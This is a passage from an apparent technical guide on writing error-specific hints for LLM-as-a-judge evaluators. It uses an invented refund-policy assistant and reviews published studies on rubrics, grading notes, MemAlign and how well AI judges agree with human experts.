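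A document can also mislead a judge if it is wrong or incomplete. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges that checked the values AI agents passed to software tools. When the reference text gave a wrong value instead of the correct one, the judges accepted 15 to 57 percentage points fewer correct values on two of the benchmarks. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges had a record of which technical standards had replaced which. When the record left out some replacements, Gemini caught 4 of 24 errors, down from 22, and GPT-5.5 caught 10, down from 24, although both judges also had the texts of the standards. An order record with missing deliveries could mislead the shop's judge in a similar way.

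A hint makes most sense when the standard is clear, the judge has the evidence, the assistant keeps making the error and code can't detect it. Suppose the expert rereads the 9 missed deadline answers and the 7 missed fee answers and finds that all meet these conditions. In the deadline answers, for instance, the judge had the evidence because the customer had written when the parcel arrived.

### Ordering the candidates

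A shop with many candidates can rank them by the harm that currently gets past the judge:

$$\text{priority} = \text{frequency} \times \text{miss rate} \times \text{harm}$$

Frequency is the share of all answers that have the error, and the miss rate is 1 minus the failure recall for that type. Their product is the share of answers that have the error and still pass the judge, which is 9% for the deadline, 7% for the fee and 2% for store credit. An error that occurs in 1% of answers and that the judge always misses therefore ranks above one that occurs in 10% of answers and that the judge misses 5% of the time.

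Harm is usually a guess, but the shop can calculate how wrong the guess would have to be to change the ranking. The expert in this example considers the harms roughly equal, and a wrong promise of cash would have to do 3.5 times as much harm as a forgotten fee for the two error types to rank equally. If refunding those customers in cash would cost the shop that much, it should probably write the store-credit hint after all. The formula also assumes that a hint would work equally well for every error type and cause no new mistakes, so the ranking only determines which hints to try first.

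The miss rates are uncertain, especially for a type with fewer than ten cases. The judge caught 2 of the 9 missing fees, and one more catch would have raised its recall from 22% to 33%. Zhang and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 6.3% to 54.7% for the same fraction, in their case the share of recurring problems that an automated check caught. The same calculation gives 52% to 95% for store credit (9 of 11) and 16% to 61% for the deadline (5 of 14). The data are fairly good grounds for treating the fee and store credit differently, but they can't show whether the judge is worse at fees or at deadlines. Even if the judge missed all three cases of a type, its true recall for that type could still be above 50%.

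A targeted search of the logs would give the shop more examples and narrow these intervals. The search can give a fair estimate of how often the judge misses an error, as long as it doesn't find mainly the blatant cases. The headphones reply, which promised a refund before the inspection, is one of the two one-off errors that the judge passed. Before the shop writes a hint for it, the expert can search for other replies that promise refunds on opened items and check whether the assistant repeats the mistake and the judge keeps passing it.

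## Writing the hint and placing it in the prompt

The shop now needs two hints, one about answers that count the return deadline from the order date and one about answers that omit the return fee. Both depend on the shop's invented policy, under which customers can return an item within 30 days of delivery and the shop deducts a fee from the refund unless the item was faulty. The policy's owner has also decided that an answer accepting a return must mention this fee, even if the customer didn't ask about it.

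### The parts of a hint

A complete hint covers five things: the situation in which it applies, what the judge should check, what counts as the error, what resembles the error but is acceptable, and how the error affects the verdict. In that order, the deadline hint could read:

> **Deadline.** This applies when the answer gives a return deadline or says that it has passed. Find the delivery date in the customer's message or the order record, and count 30 days from it. Counting from the order date is an error. Refusing a return once 30 days have passed since delivery is not an error, and neither is stating the length of the period without working out a date. Fail any answer that makes the error, even if everything else is right.

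Without the first part, the judge might look for a deadline in answers that don't need one. Without the second, it has to work out that there are two dates and that the later one matters. The fourth part helps keep the judge from failing correct refusals, which look very much like the error. The last part is easy to forget, but without it a judge can mention an error in its explanation and still pass the answer.

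The fee hint has the same parts:

> **Return fee.** When the answer tells a customer that they can return an item, check whether the item was faulty. If it was not, fail the answer if it leaves out the return fee, even if the customer did not ask about costs. Any clear mention counts, such as "we'll take the return postage off your refund". An answer about a faulty item does not need to mention the fee.

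OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a similar structure for a model that sorts content according to a written policy it receives. The policy should contain instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for violating and acceptable content, and short examples near the boundary between the two. The guide advises against words like "generally" and "usually" because they don't specify when exceptions apply. It also suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. The shop could do this by letting the judge write REVIEW when it can't find a delivery date.

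### Two bad versions of each hint

An expert who has just read a bad answer may write a hint that describes only that answer, or may try to avoid this and write one that is too vague to use.

| | Deadline | Return fee |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from one answer | "Fail an answer that tells a customer who ordered shoes on 1 June that the return period is over." | "Fail an answer that accepts the return of a kettle without mentioning the fee." |
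| Vague | "Make sure that any dates are correct." | "Make sure the answer includes everything the customer needs to know." |

The next table lists five short test answers and the verdict a judge would probably reach with each pair of hints. The verdicts are predictions for an invented example, and a real judge could reach different ones.

| Situation | Assistant's answer | Correct | Copied | Vague | Good |
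|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes ordered 1 June, delivered 28 June; customer writes on 5 July | "You ordered on 1 June, so your return period is over." | FAIL | FAIL | PASS | FAIL |
| Lamp ordered 3 May, delivered 12 May | "You can return it until 2 June, minus the return fee." | FAIL | PASS | PASS | FAIL |
| Jacket delivered 2 March; customer writes in May | "It arrived on 2 March, so the 30 days are over." | PASS | PASS | PASS | PASS |
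| Unwanted kettle | "Send it back within 30 days of delivery and we'll refund you." | FAIL | FAIL | Unclear | FAIL |
| Faulty kettle | "Send it back within 30 days of delivery and we'll refund you." | PASS | FAIL | Unclear | PASS |

With the copied hints, the judge catches the errors in the two answers the hints came from, so the hints would look perfect if the shop tested them only on those. But the judge misses the error in the answer about the lamp, where the assistant got the deadline wrong in the same way without refusing the return. It also fails a correct answer about a faulty kettle, because one of the original answers was about a kettle.

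The vague hints change little. The date given for the lamp is correct if the judge counts from the order date, and "make sure that any dates are correct" doesn't specify which date to count from. The vague fee hint is similar to the general completeness questions that didn't help the judges of medical notes.

### When a definition catches too much

A loose definition can also make a judge find an error everywhere. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) studied models that stick to a normally safe action after new facts have made it harmful. It used Gemini 3 Flash as a judge to sort 121 explanations that models gave in such cases. One category was for refusals based on an inviolable moral rule, such as a ban on deception whatever the consequences.

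The first version of this classifier counted general moral vocabulary, such as "rights" or "consent", as evidence of such a rule. When Choi and Kwon read the results, they found that it also counted arguments about consequences. A model that weighs the harm of ignoring someone's consent uses the word but treats consent as one consideration among several. They therefore required the explanation to name a moral principle, present it as inviolable, and use it as the main reason for refusing. Under the stricter definition, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 19% (4 of 21 explanations).

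Choi and Kwon report only the stricter rate, so the size of the drop is unknown. One person checked the judge by labelling 12 explanations for four features each, and 47 of the 48 labels matched the judge's. The one mismatch was again about vocabulary. A model had discussed whether the new facts might be misleading but accepted them, and the judge labelled this as distrust. The high agreement is reassuring about the judge overall, but 12 explanations probably include very few real appeals to an inviolable rule. Requiring three conditions could also make the judge miss a model that treats a principle as absolute without naming it. The shop faces the same tradeoff if it tightens a hint after seeing false alarms, so it should also look for newly missed errors.

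A clearly worded hint can still state the wrong rule. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, identified the parts of grading instructions that five judges disagreed on most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them without seeing any human grades. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other, but not detectably more with human experts. On medical conversations and chat replies, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. A model can remove an ambiguity by choosing one reading, but it may not choose the one the expert had in mind. So a model can help draft the hint, but the expert should approve the final wording.

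### Four scopes

The two refund hints apply to the whole task, so the judge reads them with every answer. A hint can also apply to one question or one answer, or the system can retrieve it from a store of past cases when a similar case comes up.

| Scope | Refund example | Main cost | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | The deadline and fee hints | A longer prompt for every answer | The hints become too many, or contradict each other |
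| One question | "This was a clearance item, so the customer can only get store credit." | Somebody writes a hint for each question | New questions have no hint |
| One answer | "The answer says 2 June, but 30 days from delivery end on 11 June." | Somebody builds and maintains a program | The program misses errors it has no rule for, or flags correct text |
| Similar past cases | The expert's verdict on an earlier kettle return | Graded cases, and a search for each answer | The most similar case may fall under a different rule |

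Hints written for a single question, sometimes called grading notes, suit a fixed set of test questions that a team reuses for months. They don't work for questions from live customers, because nobody has seen those questions before.

Each analytic hint in the COBOL study applies to one answer. Fandina and colleagues built a program that checks for more than 30 types of error. They tried appending its messages to the judge's prompt with and without an explicit instruction to address them. With the instruction, two of the four judges confirmed more than 90% of the errors the program had flagged. Such hints are very specific, and they can remove the need for the judge to do a calculation. Code alone is enough for errors it can detect reliably, so adding a judge makes most sense when the program's findings are only suspicions or when people want an explanation with the verdict.

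Databricks' *MemAlign* turns an expert's comments into general rules, which go into every prompt, and stores individual cases separately. For each new answer, it retrieves the most relevant cases and adds them to the prompt. In a test on one dataset, removing either the rules or the cases made the judge worse. Retrieval adds about 0.8 to 1 second per answer, which could matter if a customer is waiting but hardly matters when grading runs overnight. Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* asks for at least 10 graded cases and says that 50 to 100 work better, preferably with detailed reasons.

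Retrieval can return a case that looks similar but falls under a different rule. A search for cases similar to the faulty kettle could easily return the unwanted one, because the product and wording match, along with the expert's comment that the answer should have mentioned the fee. Old cases also remain in the store after a policy changes, unless somebody removes them. MemAlign lets users delete or overwrite these records. Even if users delete outdated cases, the same answer can receive a different verdict next month because the store has grown, which makes a change in the failure rate harder to interpret.

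For the refund assistant, two hints for the whole task are enough to start with. If the judge uses the right rule but keeps miscalculating the deadline, the shop can add a program to calculate it.

### Honeycomb's examples and critiques

Honeycomb built its judge's prompt around worked examples, as Husain describes in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*. The prompt gave the judge a role, information about Honeycomb's query language and some guidelines. It then showed three requests, each with the assistant's query, a critique and a verdict from Honeycomb's expert, Phillip Carter.

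In the first example, a user wanted records from one network address, and Carter approved the query because it filtered for that address without unnecessary complications. In the second, a user asked for the slowest trace (a trace is the record of one request's path through the software). The query found the longest duration but didn't group the results by trace, so it couldn't show which trace was slowest. The third example was the "per hour" query that Carter rejected. After the examples, the prompt instructed the judge to write a detailed critique of the new query and then a verdict.

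Husain improved this prompt with a spreadsheet. Each row contained a request, the assistant's query, and the judge's critique and verdict. Carter filled in his own critiques and verdicts, and Husain used the differences to revise the prompt by hand. After three rounds, the judge and Carter agreed on more than 90% of the queries. About half of the queries were bad, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with Carter only around 50% of the time.

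Reading the judge's reasoning also made Carter realise that he had been inconsistent about some edge cases, which helped him clarify his standards. But this makes the result harder to interpret, because some of the agreement may have come from Carter changing his grades rather than from Husain changing the prompt.

Husain also doesn't say which queries produced the final figure, though his guide recommends using unseen data to calculate the assistant's error rates. If Carter graded new queries in each round, the last round was close to a fair test. If Husain measured agreement on the same queries that had guided his revisions, the judge would probably do less well on new ones. Counting the three examples in the prompt would inflate the figure too, since the prompt included Carter's verdicts on them. The case is good evidence that the method is quick and practical, but weaker evidence that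 a judge built this way will agree with its expert nine times in ten.

### Stated rules or worked examples

Honeycomb's critiques contain rules. A judge can apply the ten-hour rule in the third critique to queries that look nothing like the example. If the critique had said only "bad", the judge would have had to infer what was wrong. Husain lists missing and overly terse critiques among the most common mistakes in judges' prompts, and says a critique should be detailed enough for a new employee to understand.

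Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two graders rank the same items; 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The grading instructions for one set of school essays included many examples, with explanations of their scores. When the researchers cut the examples to three, GPT-4o's agreement with people fell from 0.437 to 0.387. On another set, where the examples had no explanations, the same cut raised agreement slightly, from 0.629 to 0.644. The researchers suggest that the explanations may matter more than the scores, but the two sets also had different kinds of instructions.

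Examples also work better when they come from the same task. Adding three graded essays and some context raised GPT-4o's agreement on word choice from 0.452 to 0.554. In a test of how well models follow instructions, the examples involved different instructions with different criteria, and agreement rose only from 0.464 to 0.471. Llama 3.1 benefited less consistently, and its agreement on word choice fell from 0.547 to 0.507.

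*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) used a legal expert's comments as examples for AI judges that assessed explanations of court decisions. Nearly all the AI judges, including one that had done very badly before, then reached a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4 on one of the two questions. But the test covered only 30 documents, and the confidence intervals were too wide for the result to be reliable.

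The shop can therefore keep its stated rules and add a pair of examples to each. The two kettles are ideal for the fee hint because the assistant's answer is identical and only the situation differs. They show the judge that what matters is the fault rather than the product.

### Length, order and contradictions

According to OpenAI's guide, policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words, seem to work best in early testing, although its model can handle around 10,000 tokens. Each additional policy in a prompt causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy. These figures are for one model from 2025, and newer models may tolerate more. The two refund hints total fewer than 200 words.

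Longer prompts can also change which mistakes a judge makes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models compare answers to difficult exam questions with the correct answers. Longer prompts, with detailed instructions and more examples, barely affected accuracy, which averaged 96.5%, but they made the judges stricter. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend short prompts, which makes sense when the judge already has the correct answer and needs no special standard. The refund judge needs a special standard, but their result is a good reason to watch its pass recall when adding hints.

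The order of the criteria also matters. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six judges on prompts that required several scores at once, with the criteria in different orders. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the score depended on the criterion's place in the list. No order is known to be best for hints, so the shop should run its judge with the deadline hint first and then with the fee hint first. If many verdicts change, the judge probably has too much to do in a single prompt.

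Contradictions tend to appear when a team adds hints one at a time. Suppose the shop later notices that the judge fails short answers as unhelpful, and adds "Do not fail an answer that covers only what the customer asked." A customer asks whether they can return an unwanted lamp, and the assistant replies, "Yes, within 30 days of delivery." Under the new hint, the judge should not fail this answer, but under the fee hint it should. OpenAI recommends stating which rule takes priority when two conflict. The shop could add "except that an answer accepting a return must still mention the fee" to the new hint. Whoever adds a hint should reread all the others, which is another reason to keep the list short.

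### One judge or several

The shop could put both hints into its existing prompt or run a separate judge for each error type. Huynh and colleagues compared the two approaches on yes-or-no questions about whether an answer had followed instructions. GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.167 when it answered all the questions in one call and 0.464 when each question had its own call. The gap was nearly the same for Llama 3.1. In the combined calls, the models leaned heavily towards "yes". The gap was much smaller for essays, and for some criteria the combined call did better.

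One explanation is the halo effect, in which an early impression of an answer influences all the later judgements. Human graders show it too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found no credible evidence that models show a stronger halo effect than trained people when grading essays, although it treats the question as unresolved.

Newer models may also be less sensitive to the choice. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three recent models with a cheaper kind of classifier. They ran the models both ways, and their main conclusions held. They still prefer separate calls because of the halo effect. Separate calls multiply the number of requests, but the cost rises by much less.

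Separate judges have a disadvantage when the shop combines their verdicts. Suppose it runs a general judge, a deadline judge and a fee judge, and fails an answer if any of them does. If each wrongly fails 5% of good answers, and their mistakes are independent, the share of good answers that fail is

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$$

The judges' mistakes would probably overlap, so the share would be somewhat lower. But separate judges make it easier to see which hint causes false alarms. With only two hints, the shop can reasonably start with one judge and give a hint its own judge if the hint works alone but not alongside the other.

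### Reasons before the verdict

The shop's baseline prompt, like Honeycomb's, asks for a reason before the verdict, because a model that writes its verdict first may then just defend it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested prompts that forbid an explanation. Most judges became less consistent, especially weaker models, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly on hard comparisons. The experiment measured the judges' consistency rather than their agreement with people.

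More recent evidence is mixed. In Han and Kim's study, the prompt that asked for an explanation first produced the least agreement with doctors about medical conversations. That prompt also differed from the others in other ways, so the explanation may not have caused the low agreement. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that reducing how much their models reasoned before answering affected neither accuracy nor strictness.

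Many current models reason before they write anything visible, so it probably matters less than it used to whether the explanation comes before or after the verdict. OpenAI's guide suggests that its model decide first and then justify the decision briefly, since it has already done its hidden reasoning. The refund judge should still explain its verdict in one or two sentences. If an answer gives the wrong deadline but the judge fails it for its cold tone, the deadline hint hasn't worked, and the expert can discover that only from the explanation.

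## How much hints raise agreement with people

An ideal test would compare a judge with and without hints from error analysis, on human-labelled answers that the hint writers had never seen. No published test does exactly this. Honeycomb's figure of over 90% agreement may have been measured on queries that had guided the prompt, and the COBOL study measured how many known errors the judges found rather than how often they agreed with people. Other tests added notes about single questions, rules that software extracted from experts' comments, or just longer instructions. Results range from gains of more than 20 percentage points to large losses, so it matters what each test added to the prompt.

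### Notes that supply missing knowledge

The largest gain comes from Databricks, a data software company with an assistant that helps programmers use its software. *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge with Grading Notes* (Liu, Zaharia and Datta, 2024) describes an evaluation of this assistant on about 200 questions from internal use. General-purpose judges did badly because they didn't know the software well, so engineers spent a few days writing a short note for each question, saying what a good answer needed.

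One user asked how to delete all the tables in a schema, which is a named group of tables. Under the note, an answer should give steps to list the tables and then delete each one. It could instead delete the whole schema if it explained the risks, but it should not treat tables as views (saved queries that look like tables).

Liu and colleagues ran the assistant on two models, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, and graded both sets of answers with two judges. People passed 71.9% of the Llama 3 70B answers and 79.4% of the GPT-4o answers, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with people at those same rates.

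| Judge | Answers from | Agreement | Failure recall | Pass recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | 74.7% → 96.3% | 10% → 91% | 100% → 98% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 78.8% → 93.1% | 3% → 79% | 98% → 97% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B | 76.3% → 91.3% | 38% → 96% | 91% → 90% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | 77.5% → 84.4% | 15% → 88% | 94% → 83% |

Liu and colleagues published the agreement and the share of answers each judge passed, and the approximate recalls in the table follow from those. If people pass a share $h$ of the answers, the judge passes a share $j$, and they agree on a share $a$, then

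$$\text{share that both pass} = \frac{a + j + h - 1}{2}$$

Without notes, GPT-4 passed 96.9% of the Llama answers, people passed 71.9%, and their verdicts matched on 74.7%. They therefore agreed on a pass for (0.747 + 0.969 + 0.719 − 1)/2, or about 71.8%, of the answers, which is nearly every answer that people passed. They agreed on a fail for only about 3%, although people failed 28.1%.

GPT-4 had been passing almost every answer. With the notes, it rejected far more bad answers and hardly any more good ones. GPT-4 Turbo also rejected far more bad answers, but it became too strict with GPT-4o's answers, passing 68.8% of them while people passed 79.4%. Liu and colleagues also tried a different general prompt and a prompt with one good and one bad example. These changed agreement by less than two percentage points, which suggests that agreement rose because of the knowledge in the notes.

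The gain is probably somewhat inflated. Some people both wrote notes and labelled answers, so when a question had several good solutions, the note and the label could both reflect one engineer's preference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such brief notes would rarely force a single solution. They also have no figure for how often two engineers agreed, so nobody can tell whether 96.3% is higher than a second person would have scored.

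A grading note is more like a short reference answer than a hint, although the warning about views would fit well in a hint. A hint has to work for every question, so it should usually raise agreement with people less than a grading note does.

### Rules distilled from experts' comments

MemAlign is a Databricks tool that turns feedback into general rules and also retrieves similar past cases. To test it at launch on answers it hadn't seen, Databricks gave it up to 50 training examples from each dataset and held back the rest. The datasets covered correctness, faithfulness to a source, safety, preferences between answers, and narrower criteria such as humour. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge.

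With MemAlign, judges' accuracy on the training examples often exceeded 90%, while tools that rewrite prompts automatically tended to level off between 70% and 90%. That 90% figure is a poor guide to accuracy on new answers, because the judge may have retrieved the example it was grading, along with the correct verdict. On unseen examples, MemAlign did better than those tools at judging correctness and about as well on the other tasks.

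Databricks found visible improvement after only 2 to 10 examples. With five or fewer examples, written feedback worked slightly better than labels alone, and the gap narrowed with more examples.

Nosov, Martinović and colleagues report clearer numbers in a follow-up, *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*. They tested nine judges of notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. A Databricks coding agent wrote 50 notebooks, and experts scored each from 1 to 3 on up to nine aspects, with a short reason. The team split the notebooks into four groups and tested the judges on each group after training them on the other three, so no judge had been trained on feedback about a notebook it was grading.

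They measured the average distance between the judge's score and the expert's. In the table, a negative change is an improvement.

| Aspect | Error at the start | Change with rules and cases | Change with rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | 0.680 | −0.500 | −0.420 |
| Using the model | 0.562 | −0.438 | −0.294 (not significant) |
| Filling in missing data | 0.474 | −0.421 | none |
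| Logging experiments | 0.062 | not significant | +0.334 |

The last column is the most relevant to hints, because rules that go into every prompt are much like hints. Rules alone produced most of the gain on model training and none on missing data. They also made the judge much worse at scoring experiment logs, which it had already scored almost exactly as the experts did. That supports the refund shop's decision to skip store credit.

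The retrieved cases were useful for almost everything except data exploration, although Nosov and colleagues had expected that, with only 50 notebooks, the cases would often be too dissimilar to help. The experts themselves disagreed most on data exploration. For that aspect, the full system made the error slightly (though not significantly) larger, and leaving out the cases may have helped.

Software wrote these rules, and a person who had read the failures might have written better ones. The samples are also small. Missing data can be scored only in notebooks that have some, and the drop in error from 0.474 to 0.053 would match a total of 9 points falling to 1 across 19 notebooks. Databricks, which sells the platform that MemAlign runs on, ran both tests itself. The second test is more convincing than the first because it used cross-validation, but an independent replication would be stronger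 evidence than either.

### Longer and clearer instructions

Many judges work from vague instructions. One rubric for short stories gives a 2 to a story that is "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements". *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to sharpen such rubrics when people have left scores but no reasons. A reasoning model rated each item 16 times, and the researchers kept the first attempt that matched the human score, hoping its reasoning would resemble the person's. A language model then turned the collected reasoning into a step-by-step procedure and fuller descriptions of each score.

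The researchers tested the new rubrics on held-out stories, essays, summaries, translations and chat replies, with four judges that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Average agreement with people, measured by Kendall's tau, rose from 0.316 to 0.361 with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and to 0.341 with reasoning from gpt-oss-120b. With DeepSeek's reasoning, agreement rose on all eight ratings, but only three of the gains were statistically significant. The gains ranged from 0.016 for the correctness of chat replies to 0.084 for the complexity of stories. With gpt-oss's reasoning, agreement on complexity fell.

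This is a fair test of clearer instructions, but the method discards the cases that error analysis would start from. If none of the 16 attempts reached the human's score, the item contributed nothing to the new rubric. In some of those cases, the person had probably noticed something the model kept missing. A hint about what the model missed might help more than these gains suggest.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* that elaborate prompts mostly didn't help. Their study for RAND, a research organisation, compared a plain expert rubric with four more complex methods. The headline reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points with the plain rubric comes from comparing capable judges with weaker models using the same kind of rubric, so it doesn't isolate the prompt's effect. The table compares results for the same model using the plain rubric and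 a version that a language model had expanded with a persona, detailed criteria and edge cases. The error is the average distance from the experts' score, as a share of the scale.

| Task | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, expanded | Claude 3.5 Haiku, plain | Claude 3.5 Haiku, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.137 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.436 | 0.133 | 0.437 |
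| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.263 | 0.258 |
| Agents ordering DNA | 0.038 | 0.133 | 0.060 | 0.052 |

Across the five models and four tasks, the expanded rubric had the lower error in only 3 of 20 comparisons, and never by more than 0.008. On harmful requests, four of the five models had an error of 0.436 or 0.437 with the expanded rubric, so it probably pushed those four towards the same wrong scores.

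The model that expanded the rubric had seen the original and some of the questions, but no answers with experts' scores, so it had no way to learn where judges and experts disagreed. Dev and colleagues also tried an automatic optimiser, which learned from synthetic answers and raised GPT-4o's error on essays from 0.119 to 0.333. They suspect that it overfitted to the synthetic data. Their study is good evidence against asking a model to elaborate a rubric that experts have already written, but much weaker evidence about hints that come from reading real failures.

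The comparison by Vaugrante and Hagendorff fits this pattern. Besides the exam answers, their ten judges rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and the researchers compared these ratings with the average ratings of 10 to 15 people. Longer prompts with scoring principles and more examples made no difference for sentiment, where agreement was already 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. For toxicity, which is more subjective, agreement rose from 0.910 to 0.941. Much of that rise came from clearing up confusion about one unusual scale, from −3 to 3.

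Their finding that longer prompts barely changed accuracy on exam answers is less informative than it looks. When at least 90% of the 60 judge set-ups gave an answer the same verdict, the researchers treated that verdict as correct. This settled 553 of the 600 answers. If nearly all the judges shared a mistake, it would have counted as correct, and a prompt that fixed it would have lowered the measured accuracy.

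### Worked examples for a drug-discovery judge

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) describes a test from the drug company AstraZeneca in which five experts scored an AI assistant's answers to 30 questions. They scored completeness, relevance, clarity, and whether the assistant had stayed within its role. Of the four AI judges tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts' majority best. The researchers then used 20 of the questions to improve its prompt and the other 10 to test it. Alignment, which gave half a point for a score one step away from the majority's, rose from 0.80 to 0.86, but such a small held-out set can establish little.

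Ten questions with four scores each make 40 scores, so the judge went from 32 points to 34.5. Five scores moving one step closer would produce that gain, so it could easily be luck. The researchers had also chosen Gemini using all 30 questions, including the 10 they later tested it on, although this affects both versions of the prompt.

The optimiser added examples with the experts' scores and wrote no rules, so this wasn't really a test of hints. But the researchers also read the judge's disagreements with the experts and found a recurring cause that would make a good hint. On completeness, Gemini was stricter than the experts in all seven cases where they differed. In four of those, it withheld full marks because a table lacked a column showing how similar each new molecule was to the original. In two of the four, an expert had noticed the missing column and still called the answer complete.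 If the experts confirmed that the column was optional, one sentence in the prompt saying so might fix those four disagreements. The researchers didn't test such a sentence, and five of the seven disagreements remained after the examples were added.

### Generic steps

*ReaLMistake*, a benchmark from *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024), is the clearest case of written guidance that didn't help. Experts marked errors in 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B on three tasks: writing maths problems, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question could be answered. Twelve models then judged whether each answer contained an error. A later version of GPT-4 caught only 12% of the faulty fact checks written by GPT-4, whereas experts caught nearly all of them.

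The researchers added four steps to the prompt: read the input carefully, read the response carefully, check and explain whether the response meets each requirement, and then choose a verdict. The effect was erratic across the six sets of answers. The later GPT-4's failure recall changed by between −7.8 and +4.6 percentage points, while Claude 3 Opus's rose 19.5 points on one set and fell 31.8 on another.

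These steps contain no information about refund replies or COBOL programs, so they would fit either. The refund hints, by contrast, tell the judge to count from the delivery date and to look for the fee. Reading more carefully wouldn't have helped the judge when an answer in *ReaLMistake* contained a factual mistake that it didn't recognise.

None of these studies compared generic steps with error-specific hints on the same answers. The closest comparison is the Databricks assistant, where changes to the general prompt moved agreement by less than two points and the notes moved it by 7 to 22 points. It seems reasonable to expect a hint to help more when it gives the judge more new information.

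### How much room there is for improvement

At the refund shop, the judge disagrees with the expert on 26 of 100 answers. In 16 of those, the judge missed a deadline or fee error. If the two hints fixed all 16 and caused no new mistakes, agreement would rise from 74% to 90%, and failure recall from 50% to 90%. The hints can't do better than that on these answers unless they also help with other errors.

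Disagreement between people also limits the gain. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) tested AI judges on answers to riddles from many cultures. Without examples in the prompt, the judges agreed with two human graders on correctness at a kappa of 0.79 to 0.81, close to the graders' agreement with each other. Adding ten examples changed kappa by about 0.01 or less.

In *AlphaDiana* (2026), GPT-5.6 labelled errors in the records of AI agents. It agreed with one human annotator on 84.5% of the labels and with another on 91.5%, an average of 88.0%. The two annotators agreed with each other on 86.8%. A hint that brought the judge closer to the first annotator could easily move it away from the second, so the average might not change.

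Agreement between people is often called a ceiling, but a judge can exceed it. Suppose that experts apply a pass-or-fail policy correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$$

If experts are each independently right 90% of the time, a perfect judge would agree with any one of them 90% of the time and with the majority of five about 99% of the time. Granqvist and colleagues note this asymmetry in their own data, where the judge agreed better with the majority than the experts did with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) therefore reports two human baselines when it compares judges with a pooled human label, one for agreement between people and one matched to the pooled-label comparison.

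A judge can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other and still have room to improve. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a Llama judge to classify what happened to a model's claim after a user disputed it. The judge agreed with an expert at a kappa of 0.52, and two experts agreed with each other at 0.54, which looks like the most a judge could reach. Yet on the answers where both experts chose the same one of four labels, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time. When the researchers merged the four labels into two, for keeping or dropping the claim, this rose to 85.2%. The experts shared finer distinctions that the judge wasn't making, and a hint might be able to explain them.

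The refund shop can look for this by having a second person grade some of the answers. Errors that both people catch and the judge misses are the best candidates for a hint.

### Whether newer judges gain less

Stronger judges seem to gain less from general guidance. In a Databricks test on a single criterion, GPT-4.1-mini started well behind the strongest models but matched GPT-5.2 after 50 examples. Dev and colleagues found a similar pattern on biology answers when the judge checked one required item at a time. The error fell from 0.263 to 0.155 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 0.175 to 0.148 for GPT-4o mini, but rose slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Most of these differences are within the margin of error. The larger models could apparently keep track of the whole list without help.

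But newer judges still lack some knowledge. In *JuICE*, the study of cultural errors in stories and advice, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the errors, and fewer than half of the passages it flagged were real errors. Judges detected the subtler cultural errors better when the researchers gave them definitions and examples of each error type. This guidance is similar to a set of hints, but the error types came mainly from an existing theory of cultural meaning rather than from reading what the judges had missed.

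None of these studies gave the same error-specific hints to an old judge and a new one, so the size of any decline is unknown. It probably depends on the hint. A newer model might infer from the policy that the 30 days start at delivery, so the deadline hint would add little. But the shop decided that an answer must mention the fee even when the customer didn't ask. That decision isn't in the policy document or in any model's training data, so even a very capable judge would need the hint.

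## How hints distract or tilt the judge

A correct hint can still make the judge worse. The shop's deadline hint might help the judge catch wrong deadlines but distract it from false promises of cash. It might also make the judge fail correct refusals, or report a wrong deadline mainly because the prompt mentioned one. These changes may not show up in agreement. If the two refund hints fixed all 16 deadline and fee misses but made the judge wrongly fail 16 more good answers, agreement would stay at 74% while pass recall fell from 90% to 63%.

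### Narrowed attention

The COBOL study by Fandina and colleagues suggests that hints can distract a judge from errors the hints don't mention. The team had a language model write 100 programs with realistic errors, and experts confirmed the errors. Two of IBM's judges then graded the programs. Over several rounds, the experts sorted what the judges had missed into six categories: calls to other programs, error handling, use of system resources, saving and restoring state, data access, and file set-up. They used these categories to build the program that writes the hints.

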